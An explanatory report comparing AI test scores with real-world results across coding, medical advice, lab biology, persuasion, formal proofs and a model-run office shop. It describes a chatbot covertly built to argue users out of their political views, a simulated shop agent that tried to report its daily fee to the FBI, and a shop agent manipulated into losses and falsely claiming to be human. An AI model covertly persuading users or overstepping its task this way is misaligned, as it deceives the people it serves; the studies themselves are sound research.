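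Timing had also become difficult, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was busy. METR concludes that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to estimate how much the missing tasks and people could affect the result. With assumptions chosen to favour AI, it gets a speedup of about 20%. The true figure could be higher, because a reanalysis can't include tasks that developers never submitted.

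METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study that avoids this problem by giving everyone the same task. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

That is evidence that a newer model can help people more. Merali found no such evidence in the quality of the consultants' and analysts' work. But nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so we can't tell how much either model helped. The result also comes from a laboratory, on a task that suits AI unusually well because a clock can measure whether the program has become faster.

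### Twice as many changes, and who reads them

Researchers who struggle to recruit people to work without AI can instead follow a company as its staff adopt it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double output within a year. The measure of output was merged pull requests per developer. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers over 28 months.

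The company reached its target in the tenth month. An active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 to 61 changed lines, which suggests that developers didn't raise the count by cutting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase that the researchers attribute to AI.

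It is less clear how much of the doubling AI caused. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the total gain was about 50% at the level of use developers had reached by April 2026. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time in early 2026, and might be due to better models, automatic reviewing or something unrelated to AI. AI therefore increased output by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.1.

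Field data can come from favourable conditions, just as laboratory data can. This company put no limit on spending for AI tools and had many new projects. In code started since 2022, AI adoption was associated with a 44% rise in output. In older code the rise was 12%, which could be due to chance. That smaller figure is closer to what METR found with experienced developers on mature projects. He et al. suggest reading their estimates as an upper bound on the industry average, but the heaviest users at the company roughly tripled their output.

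All the extra code had to go through review. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times what it had been, while the number of reviewers rose by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company responded by having AI systems review most of the code. People then reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and commented on 21%, down from 39%.

The change is larger in absolute numbers. In early 2025, about 11 of every 100 pull requests went through without human review. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review.

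Code quality did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. These measures are coarse, because a team usually reverses a change only if someone notices a serious problem soon afterwards, and code that is hard to understand may cause trouble years later. The number of repairs per developer also grew to 2.6 times its earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers had no records of the original faults, so they couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old problems or new ones.

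### From code to releases

A merged change still has to reach users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured output at each stage for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared how the two groups' output changed. The table shows the combined effect of all the AI tools they studied. A value of 1 means no effect.

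| What the researchers counted | Output with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Developers thus made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) but released only 30% more software. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because the 180% includes agents that work on their own after receiving a task. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers estimated no effect of those agents on releases, because the agents can't release software themselves. Without them, commits rose by 140%.

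Part of the drop from lines of code to commits probably isn't a loss either, since AI systems can use many lines where a person would use few. A release may also contain more than it used to. If a team releases on a fixed monthly schedule, AI could double the number of new features without changing the number of releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to a bottleneck. Each stage needs the output of the previous stage and some human work, such as reviewing, testing or deciding what to publish, and neither can easily replace the other. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the *elasticity of substitution*. A value of zero means extra code adds nothing without extra human work, and higher values mean code can more easily replace that work. The researchers estimate a value of 0.25.

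For a single stage at which the two inputs matter equally, that value gives

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

where every quantity is 1 before AI arrives. The equal weights are an assumption made here to keep the example simple. If AI raises the amount of code to 2.8 and human work stays at 1, output rises to only 1.24. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it to no more than 1.26. If the team also doubles the human work, output rises to 2.27. A company in this position would gain far more from additional reviewers than from a better model, unless the model can do the reviewing.

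Reviewing and testing thus limit a software team much as thinking time limits a writer with a faster keyboard.

More software releases don't necessarily lead to more use. Demirer and colleagues examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any. A larger share of new apps fails to attract even a modest audience. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The study excludes software that companies write for themselves, where finding an audience is less of a problem.

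### Tests built from paid projects

Some benchmarks now use work that clients have bought. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) is based on 240 completed freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture, game development and data analysis, which took the freelancers about 29 hours on average. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and delivers a finished product. Human graders compare it with the freelancer's version and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good.

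When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

This grading is much closer to acceptance in real use than an automatic test is, because a person looks at the whole product and files that won't open count as failures. But Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require discussion with the client or teamwork. A real client may change the brief halfway through, or ask for a different colour after seeing a first draft. Working with a client could make real projects harder for an agent than those in the index, but it could also make them easier, since the client's comments would turn some near misses into acceptable work.

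The score also leaves out the work of finding the failures. A client who orders ten such projects from Fable 5.2 can expect about four acceptable results but has to inspect all ten, and inspecting an architectural plan takes some knowledge of architecture. But 100% would be an unfair standard, because METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human solutions they saw, and a second freelancer would probably not match the first on every project.

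OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) has a similar design but gave a very different result. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, and other professionals compared a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which was which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did as well as or better than the human on 47.6% of the tasks. The tasks were shorter, averaging about seven hours, and had precise instructions. Most called for documents, spreadsheets or slides. In autumn 2025, someone could have cited either 48% or 2.5% as the share of professional work that the best AI system did acceptably.

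Employers may apply yet another standard to their own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. One organisation's tasks can't represent all office work, but the people who judged the results were the ones who needed the tasks done.

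### Closing or moving

None of these test scores is enough to estimate the level of performance in use without a check on local work. The right correction differed by a factor of more than two between pytest and scikit-learn, even though both use the same programming language and the same kind of review.

Rankings are more dependable when the differences between systems are large. Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis's general index, and on paid projects it scores about twice as high as its nearest reported rivals. GPT-5's fall from second place to joint last among METR's five models suggests that smaller leads are less dependable, particularly between developers whose models write code differently.

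Test scores have predicted the direction of the trend but not its size. Acceptance by METR's maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, which would mean a widening gap. But when METR kept only the models that had led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In the company that He and colleagues studied, AI users' lead over non-users did not grow after any of three major model releases. That estimate is also imprecise because only 36 developers were still working without AI by the last release.

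METR recorded why maintainers rejected solutions. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate hardly rose, but many solutions that would once have failed the tests now passed them and failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality, so the gap between passing tests and being accepted began to narrow. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on freelance projects suggests that the gap has kept narrowing, at least for work that one agent can do from a complete brief.

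Acceptance can also rise because reviewers ask for less. At the company with the doubled output, developers still merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%, while people read a much smaller share of them. Faults that reviewers no longer catch will surface later, in the running program. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams. In these data, individual output had risen by May 2026, but review time, faults per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster. Faros has a commercial interest in such findings, and the stable rate of reversals at the company He and colleagues studied is more reassuring. But reversals include only the faults that a team chose to fix by undoing the change, whereas incidents include those that users noticed first.

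## AI advice that takes effect through a person

A chatbot may recognise meningitis from a written description, but someone with the disease benefits only if they describe the right symptoms, believe the answer and reach a doctor. They might leave out the stiff neck, dismiss the warning or live hours from the nearest hospital. These problems don't affect the chatbot's score on a medical exam, so we expect test scores to overstate how much AI advice helps people.

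### Medical advice for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student suddenly getting a severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms.

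Each participant played the patient in one or two scenarios, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind that choice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time.

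The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people who used models. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs, which implies a success rate of up to 48%.

This was an *uplift trial*, an experiment that compares people who have an AI system with people who don't. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' scores. It is separate from the gap between the model's score alone and the score of people using it. If a model alone gets 95% of cases right, people using it get 60% and people without it get 40%, the gap is 35 points, but the model still helps by 20 points. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, the gap for naming conditions was at least 60 points and the uplift was negative.

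The participants weren't ill, and they earned £2.25 for taking part. A real patient would have more reason to be careful, but would also have to notice which symptoms matter, whereas the participants had them in writing. We therefore can't tell from the trial whether the gap would be larger or smaller for real patients.

### What users leave out

The researchers searched each conversation for the conditions the model had mentioned. This shows how much was lost before the model answered and how much was lost afterwards.

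| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a user | Relevant conditions in the user's final answer (average, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |

On average, the models' success rate fell from about 95% to 69% when a person described the problem. A different model scored highest in each column. Command R+ did worst with the full scenario and best in conversation, yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions. The differences between models are small compared with the uncertainty, but a buyer could not have used the first column to choose the most helpful model.

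Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and in nine of those the user never added more symptoms. The models also made mistakes. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One user received the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

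*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a patient's own account and a well-formed medical question the *preformulation gap*. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. Much of diagnosis depends on getting the right information from the patient. In a 1975 study of 80 new patients, doctors' diagnosis based on the referral letter and the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

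Exam questions don't require that work. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) points out that licensing exam questions supply all the necessary information in one prompt, and that the model's answer counts as the final decision. Bean and colleagues gave the three models 236 exam questions about the conditions in their scenarios. For every combination of model and scenario, the model scored higher on the exam questions than its users did at naming conditions. In several cases the model scored above 80% and its users below 20%.

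The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with the users' results, so a developer could not have used them to find the medical topics that users were likely to get wrong.

### Simulated users

Testing with real people is slow and expensive, so some developers use *simulated users*: one language model plays the patient and talks to the model under test. Bean and colleagues tried this with their own scenarios. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time. Their scores for naming conditions were closer to the real participants' scores than those of the models alone, but the simulated patients still did much better than people.

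The simulated patients were also much too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. Real people vary more, presumably because one forgets to mention a fever and another asks only whether stress could be causing the symptoms.

The simulations were poor predictors of which scenarios people would find difficult. When simulated patients did 10 percentage points better on one scenario than on another at choosing a level of care, real participants did only 2 to 3 points better. At naming conditions, simulated patients' performance was unrelated to real participants' performance. A developer might still use simulated patients to find obvious faults before a trial, but they can't replace the trial.

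### Newer models and trained users

The data come from August to October 2024, and models have improved a great deal since then. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three later models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes an evaluation of ChatGPT Health in which the system advised patients in more than half of emergencies to see someone within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

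The ChatGPT Health evaluation also shows that the advice depends on how the case is described. When the description included a friend or relative playing down the symptoms, the advice in borderline cases was far more likely to change, mostly towards less urgent care. The odds of a change were 11.7 times as high, although the 95% confidence interval is wide (3.7 to 36.6).

These evaluations measured the advice, not what members of the public did with it, so they don't show whether the gap that Bean and colleagues found has narrowed. Better models might ask more of the right questions, but Merali found that consultants and analysts produced no better work with the strongest models than with weaker ones.

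People with some medical training can benefit greatly from AI advice. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked on cases of joint and immune disease. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and 0%.

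Training probably helps students describe a case and judge the answer. The choice of cases also matters. A model has more room to help when nobody can identify the disease unaided, but the scenarios for the public involved common conditions that many people could recognise themselves. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their results might differ for rare conditions.

### Whether people take the advice

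In the trial with the public, users often left the models' correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but less than 34.5% of final answers contained one.

The users had the same difficulty as someone choosing among several AI answers without a verifier. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Users named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. One user trusted the model because "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another held back information to test it.

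A tool in Kenya avoided several of these difficulties. Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship. Its tool, AI Consult, checks the notes the officer types during the visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for moderate concerns and a red pop-up for serious ones. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert but may ignore its advice.

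Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri, who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She says that without the tool she would have missed a possible heart defect and sent the child home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda, which had given an AI decision-support tool to a random half of its clinicians. Independent doctors rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

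In absolute terms, the tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in one in 14. The implied rate of treatment errors fell from roughly 57% of visits to 50%, so by the raters' standard, half of the patients still received flawed treatment. That standard was somewhat subjective, because two doctors rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper.

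The tool ran on GPT-4o, one of the three models that had failed to help the public, so the difference in results must come largely from who used it and how. The clinicians didn't have to think of a question, because the tool read notes they were writing anyway. They had examined the patient and knew which findings to record. They were also better able than the public to judge the advice.

### Fitting the tool to the work

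Penda had to work hard to get clinicians to use the advice. In the first version, they had to click a button to ask for it, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The second version ran automatically, but it still needed many changes:

- Penda first considered checking the notes when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, the clinician had usually explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change it. Penda therefore had the tool check each part of the notes as soon as the clinician moved on to the next.
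- Early versions raised too many red alerts about missing details of the patient's history. Penda relaxed the threshold so that clinicians would not start ignoring alerts.
- Replies became slow when many clinicians used the tool at once. Penda rewrote the software to bring the average below three seconds.
- Clinicians used to wait in case an alert was on its way, so Penda added the green tick.

Even so, the tool made little difference in its first month, when 35 to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert. The share was about the same in the control group, where the software recorded alerts without showing them. Penda then chose respected colleagues to coach the other clinicians and told clinicians how their use of the tool compared with their peers'. The share of visits with an unresolved alert fell to 20% in the group shown the alerts and stayed at 40% in the control group.

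The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, which could be due to chance, and 12.7% in the main period that followed. These estimates are too uncertain to prove that the coaching tripled the benefit, and the software had also become faster. But the model, GPT-4o, was the same throughout, so testing it alone could not have predicted the change.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later ran a randomised trial of the tool with 9,691 patients, giving clinicians no extra incentives to follow its advice (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The panel considered the clinicians' choice to follow the advice or not justified in just 28.4%. Trained users thus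 also neglect good advice, even when the software shows it to them.

### Better decisions and healthier patients

Clinicians with the tool also made better decisions in the randomised trial. Their odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan were both about 1.7 times those of the control group. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the effect was between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. In the earlier study, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the control group said they weren't feeling better after eight days, a difference that could be due to chance.

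Part of the explanation is that most patients in primary care recover even if the clinician makes a mistake. With a failure rate of 2%, a perfect tool could prevent only 20 failures per 1,000 patients. Recovery also depends on things outside the clinic, such as whether patients can afford the medicine and remember to take it. The researchers estimated that they would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on rare events like hospital admission.

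The size of the gap depends on where researchers measure performance. AI Consult improved the notes and treatment plans, but nobody has shown that it makes patients healthier.

The setting can also prevent a system from giving any advice. In 2020, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google described a system that detected diabetic eye disease from photographs. It had matched specialists in laboratory tests. But when nurses in Thai clinics began to use the system, it rejected about a fifth of their photographs as too poor to assess. Few of the clinics had a room the nurses could darken to get a good picture. Patients with a rejected photograph had to see a specialist elsewhere, and slow internet connections delayed the results for everyone else.

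A poor photograph, like an incomplete description of symptoms, gives an AI system too little information. But better wording could not fix the nurses' photographs, because the lighting in the room caused the problem.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Leading models outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory biology, so some people worry that AI could help beginners do dangerous work. Two uplift trials from 2026 measured how much AI helps beginners, one on written questions and one in a laboratory.

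In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people without expertise answered written questions and did computer-based tasks. Access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one virology test, it rose from 5.1% to 27.7%. With models, the novices often scored nearly as high as the models alone or human experts, and sometimes higher.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) moved the test into a physical laboratory. The study recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for 39 sessions of four hours each. Everyone had the internet, and a random half also had the leading models of mid-2025 with the safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

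The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). However, people with models tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the contrast with written tests. Experts write the test questions in precise technical language, while beginners may not know what to ask and can't easily tell when an answer is wrong. Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching than by reading. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a picture to one.

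The results don't show which of these reasons matters most. A written test removes nearly all of the obstacles, because it supplies the question and requires no manual skill. Using the models more doesn't seem to solve the problem, since heavier users were not significantly more successful at the one task for which the researchers could make this comparison.

The trial also does not rule out a substantial effect. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with models and 12% without, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Combining the results from all five tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

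### Why a safety evaluator may still use the higher figure

An employer who wants to know what beginners will achieve with a model should use the laboratory trial. A safety evaluator, who worries about the most skilled users, also has reason to consider the written scores, because the trial measured ordinary novices after four hours of training in using language models. A more experienced user might describe problems better, notice more errors and get closer to what the model can do.

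Another reason is that trials take time. The trial ran from June to August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, after newer models had appeared. An evaluator can give a new model a written test within days, but can't repeat an eight-week laboratory trial for every release. If evaluators assumed that each new model helped novices as little as the models of mid-2025, they could miss a large change.

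Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The written score can also be misused, since a model that answers 60% of expert questions correctly would not necessarily enable 60% of beginners to succeed in a laboratory. The score is better evidence of the knowledge a model could supply, and evaluators still need trials to learn how much of that knowledge people can turn into results.

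Uplift trials also have weaknesses. A trial needs very many participants to detect a difference when few people succeed in either group, and there is little room for improvement when most people succeed without AI. A model will also seem more useful if people in the control group have only a textbook than if they have the whole internet. As METR found with software developers, people who depend on AI may refuse to join a group that has to work without it.

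### Persuasion in paid conversations

In persuasion, the user may not have asked for advice at all. The question is whether the conversation changes what they believe or do.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, including debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Members of the public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader by text and rated it again. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points relative to a control conversation, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

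Speed accounts for much of AI's advantage. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. AI also beat professional fundraisers, raising donations to a charity by 21.3 pence for each £1 available to participants, compared with 6.6 pence for the fundraisers.

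These are laboratory figures, though the donations were real. The researchers paid people to have conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and most people would not choose to debate a policy with a chatbot for that long. AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered again five to ten months later, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

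### Persuasion in ordinary use

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could persuade people during everyday use. They built a chatbot, and 3,160 people used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It did this only when the subject fitted the conversation, such as when someone asked about jobs or money.

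The other participants used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds about basic income. That conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). On a more precise scale that combined three questions, the effect of the open conversation was about ten times as large (0.36 versus 0.034 standard deviations).

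The message often did not reach participants. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the covert version had encountered the subject, even though the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested topics to make the subject more likely to come up, but by the end 40% had still not encountered it.

Exposure explains only part of the difference. The covert version raised the share of people who received at least one argument by 51 percentage points. If these people had changed their views by 0.36 standard deviations, as in the open conversation, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 standard deviations. The actual effect was 0.034, about a fifth of that, so even people who received an argument changed their views much less than people did after the open conversation.

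The covert message was weaker, with sentences about basic income totaling a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing probably also mattered, because the researchers measured opinions immediately after the open conversation but often days or weeks after a covert argument. Among people with an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of receiving the message was 0.14, twice the estimate for everyone who received it. This comparison is only suggestive, since these people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

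Distrust seems to have played a smaller part. People with the covert version were slightly more likely to say the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it, but they trusted it about as much as other participants. Participants who had trusted the chatbot most before the experiment moved somewhat more than the rest, although that difference could be due to chance.

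The tenfold difference can't be attributed to the setting alone, because the researchers also changed the style of persuasion. In a separate test, they paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was set up to present it favourably. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, about half as much as after the open conversation about basic income and five times as much as after the covert arguments. The topic was different, but the result suggests that a discreet instruction can work reasonably well when the conversation is certain to happen.

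Velez and colleagues did not test open persuasion in daily life, where someone might ask a chatbot how to vote and read a long answer. Such requests made up only about 0.01% of conversations with Claude in the United States in one week of September 2026. A company could also argue more forcefully than the researchers did, or train a model specifically to persuade, though users would then be more likely to notice. A shift of 1 point would hardly matter to any one user, but it could decide a close election if a chatbot produced it among millions of voters.

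## AI agents working without a person in between

An AI agent that works alone does not depend on a patient to mention every symptom or a clinician to act on an alert. Its performance in tests and in real use should therefore be similar when the task and the way results are checked are the same. It should do better in real use if it gets more time, attempts or computing power than testers allow.

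### Proofs that a computer can check

The gap between best-case test performance and performance in real use may be small in mathematics. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about a logic problem called 3-SAT. A day later, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented a refutation that an internal Claude model had discovered.

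A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions on variables that can each be true or false. Each condition gives three options, such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false", and at least one must hold. The task is to find out whether any choice of values satisfies the whole list. Trying every choice always works, but n variables allow 2ⁿ choices, or about a million billion for 50 variables.

*The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes the hypothesis as a claim about the worst case. It held that the time needed for the hardest lists grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), where n is the number of variables and c is a fixed number above zero. A better method could lower c, but never to zero. In the new algorithms, the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n as n grows. For example, if the exponent were n divided by log₂ n, it would be a tenth of n for about 1,000 variables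 and a twentieth for about a million.

Both companies wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step against fixed rules. A proof that passes a tester's check will therefore also pass when a mathematician who wants to use the theorem checks it.

Checking proofs with Lean also makes a single success among many attempts usable. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI used a group of 10,000 agents to resolve a famous question about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents may have divided the work, but suppose each had made its own attempt with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. We would expect ten correct proofs and 9,990 wrong ones. Lean would reject the wrong ones, so the mathematician would never have to read them. A human reviewer who accepted all the correct proofs and 1% of the wrong ones would let through about 100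 wrong proofs, and only about 1 in 11 accepted proofs would be correct.

*Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that people still have to check what Lean has proved. If a mathematician wants to show that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but writes "some" instead of "every" by mistake, Lean will accept a trivial proof. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider found that the statement OpenAI had given to Lean correctly expresses the intended result, although with a weaker bound on the running time than the paper's.

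Szeider also calculated that the faster of the two versions of OpenAI's algorithm beats trying every choice only for lists with at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (conditions). That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store such a list. How useful the proof is depends on what the user wants from it. Refuting the hypothesis matters a great deal to theorists, who had based many other results on it, but the algorithm doesn't help an engineer solve a real scheduling problem any faster.

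A correct proof also does not guarantee that anyone understands it. The website that hosts Anthropic's paper labels the text as mainly AI-generated, with "some parts" understood by people. A theorist can rely on the result anyway, but someone who hoped to learn a new technique from the proof still has to work to understand it.

Announcements of solved problems also leave out how often the AI fails. A company that solves five problems out of ten could publish the same list as one that solves five out of 5,000. To estimate the success rate, someone has to choose the problems in advance and count the failures. In February 2026, mathematicians did this with First Proof, a set of ten research problems. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and concluded that at least five of the attempts were probably correct.

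These attempts were ordinary written proofs, which take an expert to judge. OpenAI at first thought its attempt at a sixth problem was probably correct, but changed its mind after outside mathematicians discussed it. A mathematician who receives written proofs from a model has the same difficulty. The small gap therefore depends on having a proof in Lean.

### A simulated shop and a real one

The proof checker Lean can't verify whether a shop is well run, and a shop's results depend on its customers. Backlund and Petersson (2025), of the AI testing company Andon Labs, built a simulated vending machine business called *Vending-Bench*. A model starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders goods by email and sets the prices. Another language model writes the suppliers' replies. The software calculates sales from factors such as price, day of the week and weather.

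Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and goods over five runs, compared with $844 for a person who tried it once. But its worst run ended with $476, less than it had started with. Models sometimes lost track of a delivery and never recovered. In one run, a model decided to close the business, then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

Andon Labs and Anthropic then had a model run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month. *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026) describes the shop as a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad on which customers paid. The model, which the staff called Claudius, chose the goods, set the prices and talked to customers over the company's chat system. People from Andon Labs restocked the shelves.

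The shop lost money. The Decoder reports that employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes for far less than they were worth. Claudius also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online. When an employee pointed out that nearly all of its customers were getting the staff discount, Claudius announced an end to the discounts, then brought them back within days.

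The original simulation lacked several things that mattered in the office:

- Its customers bought goods or didn't, but never talked to the model. They couldn't haggle, ask for credit or request a metal cube as a joke.
- Nobody tried to trick the model for fun, which many of Anthropic's employees enjoyed doing.
- It had no free alternative nearby. Claudius charged $3 for a drink that employees could take free from another fridge.
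- It had no laws to break.

The two results don't reliably measure the gap, because the simulation figures above are for an older model than the one in the office, and the office shop was a single run whose result could have been partly luck. Still, the simulation's worst runs were a useful warning about the kind of failure to expect. At one point Claudius also became badly confused, claiming to be a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer and a red tie. Someone who had read those runs might have expected this, but the average profit alone would not have suggested it.

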